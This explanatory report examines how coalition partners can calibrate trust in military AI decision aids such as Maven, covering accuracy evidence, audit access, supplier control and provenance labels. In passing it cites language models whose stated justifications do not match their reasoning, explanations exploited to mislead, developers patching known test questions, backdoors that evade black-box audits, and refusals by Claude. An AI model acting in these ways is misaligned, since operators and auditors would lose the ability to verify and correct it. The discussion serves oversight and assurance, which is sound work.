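# Trust calibration for military AI: the visibility, accuracy and drift limits a coalition would need before relying on a system

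## What it means to trust a military AI system to the right degree

Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on a machine to how well it does a particular job. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea for automated equipment in factories and other workplaces. Armed forces now need it for AI decision-support systems, which detect, rank, summarise or recommend while a person makes the decision. Calibration is harder for the many forces that fight alongside allies, because the officer who acts on an output may serve a nation that neither built nor tested the software.

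### What the systems do

According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, almost any military job with a lot of mismatched data and a repeating cycle of decisions is a candidate for decision-support software. Its two case studies are resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air sorties, which now runs on a 72-hour timeline. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses that governments and vendors have proposed into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping enemy forces and spotting odd ship movements. Planning includes choosing artillery targets, pairing targets with weapons and drafting alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. Prediction ranges from modest uses, such as estimating when an engine will need maintenance, to very ambitious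 ones, such as judging whether a country is preparing for war. The paper leaves out missile guidance and drone swarm control because no person uses the output to make a decision.

The Maven Smart System does several of these jobs at once. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017, when its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch, and the data company Palantir became its main industrial partner after Google withdrew. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the steps from image to strike. An image-recognition model scans satellite or drone pictures and puts a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach, and an officer compares them by time to strike, distance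 and fuel. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

These outputs differ in how people can check them. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the vehicle inside it. A ranking of aircraft depends partly on facts, such as fuel, and partly on someone's choice of how to weigh fuel against speed. There may be no right answer to compare a draft plan with, even afterwards.

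### Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the US calls Operation Epic Fury, gives the best public view of how heavily militaries now use such software. The most repeated figure is that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, which HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* attributes to Central Command. CSIS writes that Maven helped to strike the targets. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, makes the stronger claim that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 of them. The difference matters because software that proposes a target has a larger part in any mistake than software that assigns an aircraft to a target analysts chose months earlier.

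On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the running total of targets above 5,500. He said that AI tools were turning work of hours or days into seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name the tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, repeated that figure in September and credited Maven with helping to reach it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the same total to the one-month mark, which looks like rounding. Over 38 days the total averages about 340 targets a day, within the CSIS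 estimate of 300 to 500 cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Harper also cites James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the Pentagon, as saying that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

All of these numbers measure activity. They don't show how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many proposals officers rejected or how many were wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war, Newsmax reported, and Klare says it is unclear whether AI contributed to the reported strike on a school in Minab on the first day. The latest public accuracy figure comes from before the war. War on the Rocks reports that in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has probably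 improved since, and CSIS believes dramatically so, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. It would be just as easy to mistake speed and scale for evidence of accuracy.

The scale of targeting affects how much people can check. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials have a public goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of 20 people to match the work of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to look at a picture but far too little to rebuild the case for a target from the original intelligence. At that pace,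 people have to rely on the software for some of the work, so it is important to know what it does well.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trust in technology has no agreed definition. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test American military equipment, counted more than a hundred definitions of it, and over 60 ways of measuring trust in AI and autonomous systems. They define trust roughly as handing a system power over some of one's goals in the belief that one could not have done better alone. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, add that trust requires vulnerability, and that someone can trust a machine without believing it has motives. Three plainer terms are enough for most purposes.

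Trustworthiness is how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions, whatever people think of it. Trust is the willingness of a person or an organisation to depend on the system. Reliance is whether people accept, check or reject its output. People often rely on a system more or less than they trust it. An officer with no faith in a detector may accept what it flags because nobody is free to check the image. Another may trust the detector completely but be forbidden by a national rule to act on its output.

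Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness. One example, described by Razin and Alexander, is the crews' trust in the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The crews had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but did neither because their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it when it reported something unusual. Patriot's success against missiles was only weak evidence that it could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Tests had covered that ability poorly, with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories before a war with tens of thousands of friendly sorties.

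Undertrust, the opposite of overtrust, leaves fewer traces. Suppose a detector has found nearly every aircraft on desert runways through a year of fair tests, but a squadron's analysts remember an older, worse version and still search every frame by eye. They lose the hours the detector should have saved and probably miss some aircraft it had found.

Trust calibration, then, is the matching of trust and reliance to trustworthiness, task by task. Matching the overall rate is not enough. Imagine a system that is right on 90 outputs out of 100, and two operators who each accept 90. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong ones. The second rejects ten at random and so, on average, accepts nine of the ten errors and throws away nine good outputs. Their rates of reliance are identical and only the first operator is any use as a check. (Probability calibration is a separate matter, and always goes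 by its full name here: it is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right.)

The idea is much older than today's AI. In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to people working with automated machines, and argued that users need to match their trust to what the machine can do. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is neglecting it where it would help, and abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must then do it. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), made appropriate reliance, rather than greater trust, the goal of design. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace trust calibration to this research, which aimed to help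 operators in industrial and other work settings decide when to rely on their tools. They also think later researchers have stretched the concept too far.

### What should earn trust

*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) argues that the need for trustworthy military AI is almost universally accepted, but that almost nobody has settled who defines "trustworthy". Plummer describes competing demands on the Pentagon from engineers, troops and lawyers. Engineers want assurance through laboratory tests, independent verification and resistance to an enemy who tampers with the training data. Troops want equipment that is easy to use and keeps working when the network fails. Lawyers and compliance officers want explanations and a human in the loop. Plummer sides with the troops. He fears that the engineers' version would produce secure but brittle systems, and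 that the lawyers' version would mostly ensure that someone can be blamed. He wants Congress to require every AI system to pass a formal operator trust assessment before it enters production.

Plummer is right that a system nobody uses is worth nothing, but he would measure trustworthiness by adoption, which only shows that people trust the system. By that standard, the doubling of Maven's users in 2026 would be strong evidence in its favour, even though the public accuracy figure has not changed since 2024. The Patriot crews would also have passed an operator trust assessment. Razin and Alexander add that vendors generally gain from maximising trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Plummer's case is stronger when he proposes that operators ask whether the system works over a poor connection, whether it lightens their mental load or adds to it, and whether it fails gracefully. These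 questions are about trustworthiness under field conditions, and laboratory tests can easily miss them.

The engineers' case for assurance has grown stronger as the number of testers has fallen. War on the Rocks describes a Pentagon strategy that requires adoption of the newest AI models within 30 days of release, while the office responsible for operational testing lost about half its staff in May 2025. The article argues that this defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. On this view, assurance would speed up adoption. But as Patriot showed, test results are reliable only for conditions like those tested.

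The case for legal accountability is stronger than Plummer allows. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. Accountability gives an organisation a reason to keep records and find out what its strikes actually hit, although it does not help the analyst who has 72 seconds and a yellow box. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

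A more basic objection is that some outputs cannot clearly be judged correct or incorrect. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, accepts reliability as the standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle verify the identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. He thinks reliability is the wrong test for software that drafts plans or estimates enemy intent, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Benk and Sokol similarly argue from decision theory that calibration presupposes that someone can say which outputs were correct, that the standard of correctness stays fixed, and that the goals and options are known in advance. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool for the shorter path and gets a correct answer, but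 the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt when a storm breaks. The hiker trusted accurate advice, but we can infer very little from that about whether the decision was good.

Pfaff would replace reliability with fit. He asks whether people and software together represent the situation well, draw plausible explanations from it and correct themselves through feedback. This is a persuasive description of good staff work, but it has two drawbacks as a basis for an agreement between nations. Commanders judge fit cycle by cycle during use, so a partner that must decide beforehand whether to join cannot yet judge it. Fit also depends on the particular team and its software, so good results with one nation's staff may not carry over to another's.

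The objection seems sound for plans but matters little for other functions. Systems such as Maven both mark vehicles and help draft plans, and an excellent record at the first is no reason to trust the second. It is therefore sensible to judge each function separately, which is close to what Probasco and colleagues advise when they ask commanders to specify what a system should and should not do.

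### Why a coalition makes it harder

Allies already share military AI tools. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Central Command has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates and has reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop Houthi targets in Yemen.

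Balis and O'Neill observe that whoever trusts a mature AI system is usually trusting its provider as well. For an ally, that means trusting the company that wrote the software, the government that bought it and the office that tested it. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon itself relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors, so an ally that accepts American assurances may be accepting a company's figures secondhand.

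The ally may also have no say when the system changes. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the model behind Maven's language tools, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Any partner whose staff had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to start again with another model because of a contract dispute it had no part in. An error can also harm a nation that did not choose the system, as when an American Patriot battery shot down a Tornado and killed its British crew.

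### An invented case

In an invented example, nations A, B and C share an aid that looks for military vehicles in overhead pictures. Nation A built and tested it, and B and C joined later. Each day the aid examines 10,000 image tiles, which are small squares cut from larger pictures, and 100 of them contain a military vehicle. The prevalence, or the share of examined tiles that contain a real target, is therefore 1 percent. The aid flags tiles it rates as likely to contain a vehicle, and an analyst from one of the three nations decides what to do about each flag.

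The invented case is deliberately easy. Every tile either holds a military vehicle or does not, and even Pfaff accepts reliability as the test for cases of this kind. Partners who could not agree about this aid would be unlikely to agree about software that drafts their plans.

Suppose an analyst from invented nation B receives a flag from the aid. Whether she should act on it depends on the answers to four questions, which her government should have settled beforehand. What can B see of the aid when A holds the training data and the test results? How accurate is the aid on the 100 tiles with a vehicle, and on the 9,900 without one? How much can the aid, or the ground in its images, change before A's tests stop applying? Who sets the limits if C is content with a false-alarm rate that B would never accept?

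## What partners need to see inside and around the system

An analyst can check one of the software's flags by opening the picture, but her government has to judge how the software performs across thousands of pictures that nobody will open. For that it needs visibility, meaning the ability to inspect a system's data, tests, workings, outputs, logs and changes. Suppliers tend to offer some of these and withhold others, so it helps to know which faults each one lets a partner find.

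### From outputs to model internals

A partner that sees only outputs learns mostly about false alarms. In the invented case, an analyst from nation B opens a flagged tile, finds a tractor and records an error. When the aid misses a tank, she gets no flag to check. B could look for misses by eye, but at a prevalence of 1 percent it would have to search 500 random tiles to learn how the aid handled about five real targets.

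Confidence scores and source labels help a little more. A score beside each flag lets analysts check the doubtful ones first, and a source label shows which sensor took the picture and when. The date can matter more than the score. A second article in War on the Rocks (2026), on British military AI, reports allegations that the strike on the school in Minab relied on out-of-date data after an algorithm identified the target. Whether a person or an algorithm picked the building, a capture date on the screen could have warned an officer. It is also easy to read too much into a score. If the invented aid gives a tile 95 percent, B can't tell from that number how often tiles with such scores contain a vehicle.

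Documents about training data and tests show where to expect trouble before anyone runs the system. If A trained the aid on desert pictures and B's forces are in a forest, B can spot the mismatch from the documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what auditors of AI need to see, describes how Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" around 2017. This amplified emotional content, and the company noticed the problem only in 2019. An outsider who read the formula might have asked about it sooner. But the paper also explains why documents can't settle how good a system is. The same data and training method can produce many different models, some more accurate or robust than others, so a partner who knows both still doesn't know how this particular model behaves.

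To find that out, B has to run the finished model on inputs of its own choosing, which auditors call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this to crash-testing a car. Before the first operation, B can test the model on pictures of its own terrain from its own sensors and count both misses and false alarms. B won't learn why the aid failed, and it will find only the failures its testers thought to look for or came across by chance. A fault that appears only when a truck carries a particular pattern of paint could go undetected through thousands of ordinary test pictures.

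Test results also go out of date, so a partner needs operating logs and change notices. The logs record what the system flagged, what people did about it and which version was running, so the partner can compare field results with test results and reconstruct an accident. With change notices, the partner knows when to test again. Neither will reveal a vehicle that the system missed and nobody later found, and a supplier that keeps the logs can leave things out of them.

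White-box access lets testers read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the values that pass through the network for a given picture. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. B could use gradients to work out which netting pattern hides a truck from the aid instead of guessing. But nobody can yet read a large network the way a programmer reads ordinary code, and the weights don't show whether A labelled its test pictures correctly or whether analysts check the flags.

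### Advice from the Pentagon's test guidebook

In February 2025 the US Defense Department issued an advisory guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. Its chapter on visibility into machine-learning models defines visibility as access to information about a model's decision-making. Ideally, people outside the development team should be able to understand what causes the outputs and when to trust the model. According to the chapter, test cases cover so few of the possible inputs that a model can pass by luck, and changes to an input that no person would notice can produce a very different output. Testers therefore need evidence that the model reaches good answers for the right reasons.

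The guidebook describes four kinds of diagnostic tool. One kind measures which parts of an input matter most. Testers can retrain the model without an input, shuffle that input's values, or use gradients to find the pixels the output is most sensitive to. Another is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). A tester makes many copies of one picture with different patches blanked out, runs the model on every copy, and fits a linear formula that relates the patches to the score. The patches with the steepest slopes mattered most for that picture and others very like it.

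Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all. If B rotates a tile by 90 degrees and the invented aid's flag disappears, B has found a fault without knowing whether the tile contains a vehicle. The last tool is runtime monitoring, which the guidebook compares to the engine sensors in a car and the flight recorder in an aircraft. Developers often remove these instruments before they field a system. The guidebook advises them to consider keeping the instruments for the system's whole life, despite the extra weight, power and cooling, because every retraining changes performance by an amount that nobody can reliably predict.

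An ally could do some of this without much help. It can run metamorphic tests if it is allowed to submit images, and LIME if it also gets a numerical score back. Gradients and retraining require the supplier's cooperation. The guidebook also warns that the contract determines how much of a contractor's training data the government can see, and therefore how much it can verify. An ally that joins later and has no contract with the company is in an even weaker position.

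According to the chapter, these tools have limits, and theory has not yet produced practical ways to map where a model will and won't work. Some faults also lie outside the model. The guidebook describes an analysis of two self-driving car accidents, in which one car dragged a pedestrian and another hit an articulated bus. The analysis found failings in oversight, design, testing and maintenance. These included road maps with the wrong number of lanes, an error that studying the neural network would not have revealed.

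### Whether black-box testing is enough

AI auditors disagree about whether the right to run tests is enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that it isn't. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about untried inputs, so testers rely on hunches about which inputs matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted by tampering with the training. Testers also can't separate a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

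A model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. However many sample conversations she reads, it might still pander in the next one. If she finds that no classifier can recover from the model's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal, she has much better grounds for thinking that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

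*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that outsiders sometimes need more than queries, depending on what they want to find out. Its main example is a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software. The law concerns outcomes, so the auditor has to compare selection rates between groups. The paper finds no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor knows what mix of applicants to test. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, work on each new version without a redesign, and don't require experts in that particular model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, concedes that the lack of insight into causes may not be pressing for short-term deployment, but regards it as a serious obstacle to governing AI in the long run.

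For the invented aid, both sides seem right about different things. B can test how often the aid misses vehicles in ordinary pictures, provided that the test tiles resemble the ones it will see in the field. That condition fails once an enemy chooses the inputs, because an enemy trying to hide tanks will search for pictures on which the aid fails, and an ordinary sample may contain none of them. To estimate how well the aid would resist deception, somebody the coalition trusts, whether or not they come from B, should attack it with full access to its internals.

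*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position and sorts access into three levels. Queries and minimal information might suit a minor update, partial access to internals and substantial information a large jump in ability, and full access a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results. The paper is concerned with dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but a coalition deciding whether to rely on a system falls into the third case. The paper also counts time as part of access. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in the paper's scheme exceed 20 working days.

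The burden of proof also affects how much a supplier will disclose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption. The supplier does best by handing over as little as possible if the auditor presumes that the system complies until evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to disclose if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A coalition would do well to presume non-compliance, so that B doesn't rely on a function until A has given it grounds to.

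### Explanations that only sound right

Suppose the invented aid attaches the reason "tracked vehicle with turret" to a flag. B's analyst looks, sees a turret and feels reassured. But the aid may have responded to tread marks in the sand, in which case it would flag the same spot after the tank had driven away. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. The analyst can't tell from the sentence on her screen whether the explanation is faithful.

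Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. They also cite work in which attackers exploited explanation methods to give misleading reasons for harmful decisions. A fluent explanation can therefore do harm by giving a busy officer another reason to accept an output she would otherwise have checked.

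Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. B could hold the aid's explanations to that standard, since an explanation that fails it is worse than none. If the aid really flagged a tile because of the turret, the score should fall when a tester blanks out the turret and hardly change when she blanks out the tread marks. Another tester should get the same result, and the pattern should hold on tiles that neither has tried.

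Front-line users may also need explanations less than most official statements suggest. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly serve designers and troubleshooters. Soldiers need to know when a system will work and when it won't, but they can learn that through training without knowing why, much as handlers do with military animals. Wood also fears that an explainable system will seem safer than it is. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly proposes replacing after-the-fact explanations with outputs that users can observe and verify. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) argues that states should give explainability a higher priority in targeting. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research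 organisations, points out that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose and commanders less willing to accept advice.

Wood seems right that an analyst with 72 seconds would find a short list of the conditions in which the aid fails far easier to use than an account of its reasoning. But he assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith, and that designers will choose cautious settings that avoid false alarms even though they cause more misses. A partner that didn't choose the settings should ask to see them. And if only one partner can diagnose a failure, the other has to wait for it each time something goes wrong.

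### Why suppliers hold back

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. Training images can reveal how much detail a country's satellites capture, and where and when they took the images. Vehicle labels can reveal what its analysts know about an enemy's equipment. A government may have good reason to keep such material even from close allies, and its rules may forbid sharing with one ally what it shares with another.

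Export controls can hinder sharing even when nobody objects to it. American rules treat the transfer of technical data about military equipment to a foreign person as an export, even if no hardware moves. A company may therefore need a licence before its engineers can brief an ally's testers, and it may have to check again whether it needs one when it releases a new version of the software.

Commercial secrecy also limits what partners can see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and notes that several laws requiring audits or risk assessments also protect trade secrets. Even modest disclosures can reveal proprietary information. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer a model's size and structure from the probabilities it returns, and that an evaluator who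 works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The government that bought the system may not be free to share information either. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts didn't secure the rights.

The hardest obstacle is probably the fear of revealing weaknesses. B most needs a list of the conditions in which the invented aid misses vehicles, but an enemy could use the same list to hide vehicles from it. Every extra reader increases the chance of a leak. A may also worry about embarrassment or losing a sale, and B can't tell from outside whether A is withholding the list for security or for these less honest reasons.

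### The supplier's hold over the model

A partner that can see everything it asked for may still lose the system, because the supplier can change the model through an update, limit it by training it to refuse certain requests or by forbidding certain uses, or withdraw it altogether. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about this power.

Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar Claude from its contractors' work. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a California judge had found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

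The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond Anthropic. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) goes further, saying that the training method alone could constrain military operations, even if the company could never touch the model again. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms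 of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

The ruling may not last. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

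Almost any American ally could make the Pentagon's argument against the Pentagon, whatever the full court decides. The War on the Rocks article on Britain describes anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" in American hands, and says that British evaluators' access to the leading models depends on trust and goodwill. France and others are building their own AI and cloud services, though this means giving up some scale and ability. A presidential memorandum of 5 June orders an end to contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology, so an ally whose own law requires such limits may have to build those limits itself.

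Better visibility protects a partner more against changes to a system than against its withdrawal. If B keeps a copy of the hypothetical aid on its own servers, it can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the aid runs on A's servers, B can submit the same set of tiles every morning and check whether the answers change, although this might miss a small update. Neither check would help if A switched the aid off. To prepare for that, B needs a copy it has the right to keep using, or a way to work without the aid.

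### Checking a claim without seeing everything

B can catch A in a false claim without seeing A's secrets. The simplest method is a sealed test set, made up of pictures and correct answers that A has never seen and so can't prepare for. A neutral test site goes further by letting both sides watch the secret model being tested on the sealed pictures. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person.

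Two other methods require less trust in the people running the test. A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a computer processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read, and it can produce a signed record of the program that ran inside it. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a model with a certain fingerprint achieved a certain score on a certain test, without revealing the weights or anything else about the model. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can use them reliably at scale. Some enclave arrangements, for example, need all parties online at once. A vehicle detector is probably much smaller than a chatbot, so the computing demands may become manageable sooner. But an enclave or a proof can only establish that a test took place as described, not that the test pictures were any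 good.

Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which auditors work on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit their tests to run on the real ones. With a sealed test set and a neutral site added, the exchange could go like this in the invented case:

1. A computes the fingerprint of the version it wants B to accept and gives B the fingerprint.
2. A builds a mock aid, which takes the same kind of tile and returns the same kind of flag but has learned only from harmless public pictures. B receives full access to it.
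3. B writes its test program on the mock aid. The program feeds in tiles, collects the flags, and counts misses and false alarms for each terrain and vehicle type.
4. B collects tiles from its own area, has its analysts record the right answers, and encrypts the lot.
5. A's security staff read the test program and confirm that it will release only the agreed totals.
6. Both sides bring their material to a computer at the neutral site. They check that the real aid matches the fingerprint, and then run the program.
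7. Both sides sign the totals. The site's staff erase the tiles, the aid and every intermediate file.

A pays for the mock aid and for the staff who review B's program. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may have few people with the right experience, and suggest common protocols and a single liaison officer to save time. B pays for its pictures, which are expensive because few tiles from ordinary coverage contain a military vehicle. Someone also has to run a site that both governments approve for their secrets.

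The results have limits too. The mock aid doesn't share the real one's peculiar faults, so B can't explore them freely and has to decide in advance what to look for. Totals show that the aid misses trucks in snow but not why, and they apply to only one version. A sealed set also becomes less reliable with use. A can train on the failures if it learns which tiles they were, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that reusing the same data from audit to audit undermines the statistics. B would have to keep collecting new tiles for as long as it used the aid.

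### Labels that stay with the data

An accurate system can still mislead people if they don't know where its input came from. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles and aircraft approaching the continent. According to a diplomatic account from the time, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), built-in checks exposed the false warning in under six minutes. The aircraft turned back. None carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

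The article then gives a hypothetical example of the same mistake with AI. Staff insert a fictional missile strike into an exercise. One AI assistant summarises the episode, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way. An officer sees three documents that agree and may take them for three confirmations, although they all come from one invented event. The article doesn't claim that this has happened, but armies already run such exercises, and in October 2026 the US Army reported testing AI planning tools with British and Polish partners.

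The remedy is a provenance label, a record of where a piece of data came from that stays attached through every summary, export and transfer between nations. Eurasia Review proposes testing these labels before a system is accepted. Exercise directors would deliberately strip a label, replay a stale briefing or send a simulated order towards a live system, then measure what got through and how quickly people regained control. Such a test is a better check than a written rule because labels most often disappear where data passes from one nation's software to another's, and nobody on either side may be checking there. Labels also help prevent ordinary errors. Just as a fictional missile must be marked "exercise", an old picture of a base needs a date because the base may since have become a school.

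### A minimum list for the invented case

Before relying on the vehicle-detection aid, invented nation B should be able to see at least the following:

- for every flag, the confidence score, the source picture, the sensor, the time of capture, the version of the aid, and whether the picture is real, synthetic or from an exercise;
- a summary of the terrain, seasons, sensors and vehicle types in A's training and test data, with the conditions in which A knows that the aid does badly;
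- the decision threshold, which is the confidence level above which the aid flags a tile, and the name of the office that can change it;
- the results of B's own sealed test, with misses and false alarms counted separately;
- a random sample of unflagged tiles from each week's operations, so that B's analysts can look for misses;
- logs of the aid's flags and of what analysts from all three nations did with them;
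- notice of every change before it takes effect, with a new fingerprint and time to repeat the test;
- a written statement of any use that A or its contractor forbids, and of who can limit the aid or switch it off;
- a report from a team that B trusts and A has cleared, which has attacked the aid with full access to its internals.

B does not need the weights, the training pictures or the reasons behind individual flags. B should keep searching by eye if A refused the sealed test, because B would have only A's word for the aid's accuracy. If A refused only the attack on the internals, B could still reasonably use the aid against an enemy that had not yet learned to hide from it.

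## Measuring accuracy when there is a right answer

If A agrees to the sealed test, B receives a page of totals for four possible outcomes. For each tile, the aid can flag a military vehicle (a true positive), miss one (a false negative), flag a tile that has none (a false positive, or false alarm) or correctly leave such a tile unflagged (a true negative). Engineers put the four counts in a grid called a confusion matrix. Nearly every accuracy figure a supplier quotes is a ratio of some of these counts, and the choice of ratio can make the same system look excellent or poor.

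### Four counts and four measures

The invented aid flags 90 percent of the tiles that hold a vehicle and leaves 98 percent of the others unflagged. On a normal day it examines 10,000 tiles, 100 of which hold a vehicle, with these results:

| | Vehicle in the tile | No vehicle in the tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the tile | 90 true positives | 198 false positives | 288 |
| Aid does not flag the tile | 10 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,712 |
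| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The four common measures are:

- Sensitivity, the share of real targets that the aid flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 90 ÷ 100 = 90 percent.
- Specificity, the share of non-targets that the aid leaves unflagged: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 9,702 ÷ 9,900 = 98 percent.
- Precision, the share of flags that are real targets: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 90 ÷ 288 = 31 percent.
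- Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the aid gets right: (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all tiles = 9,792 ÷ 10,000 = 97.9 percent.

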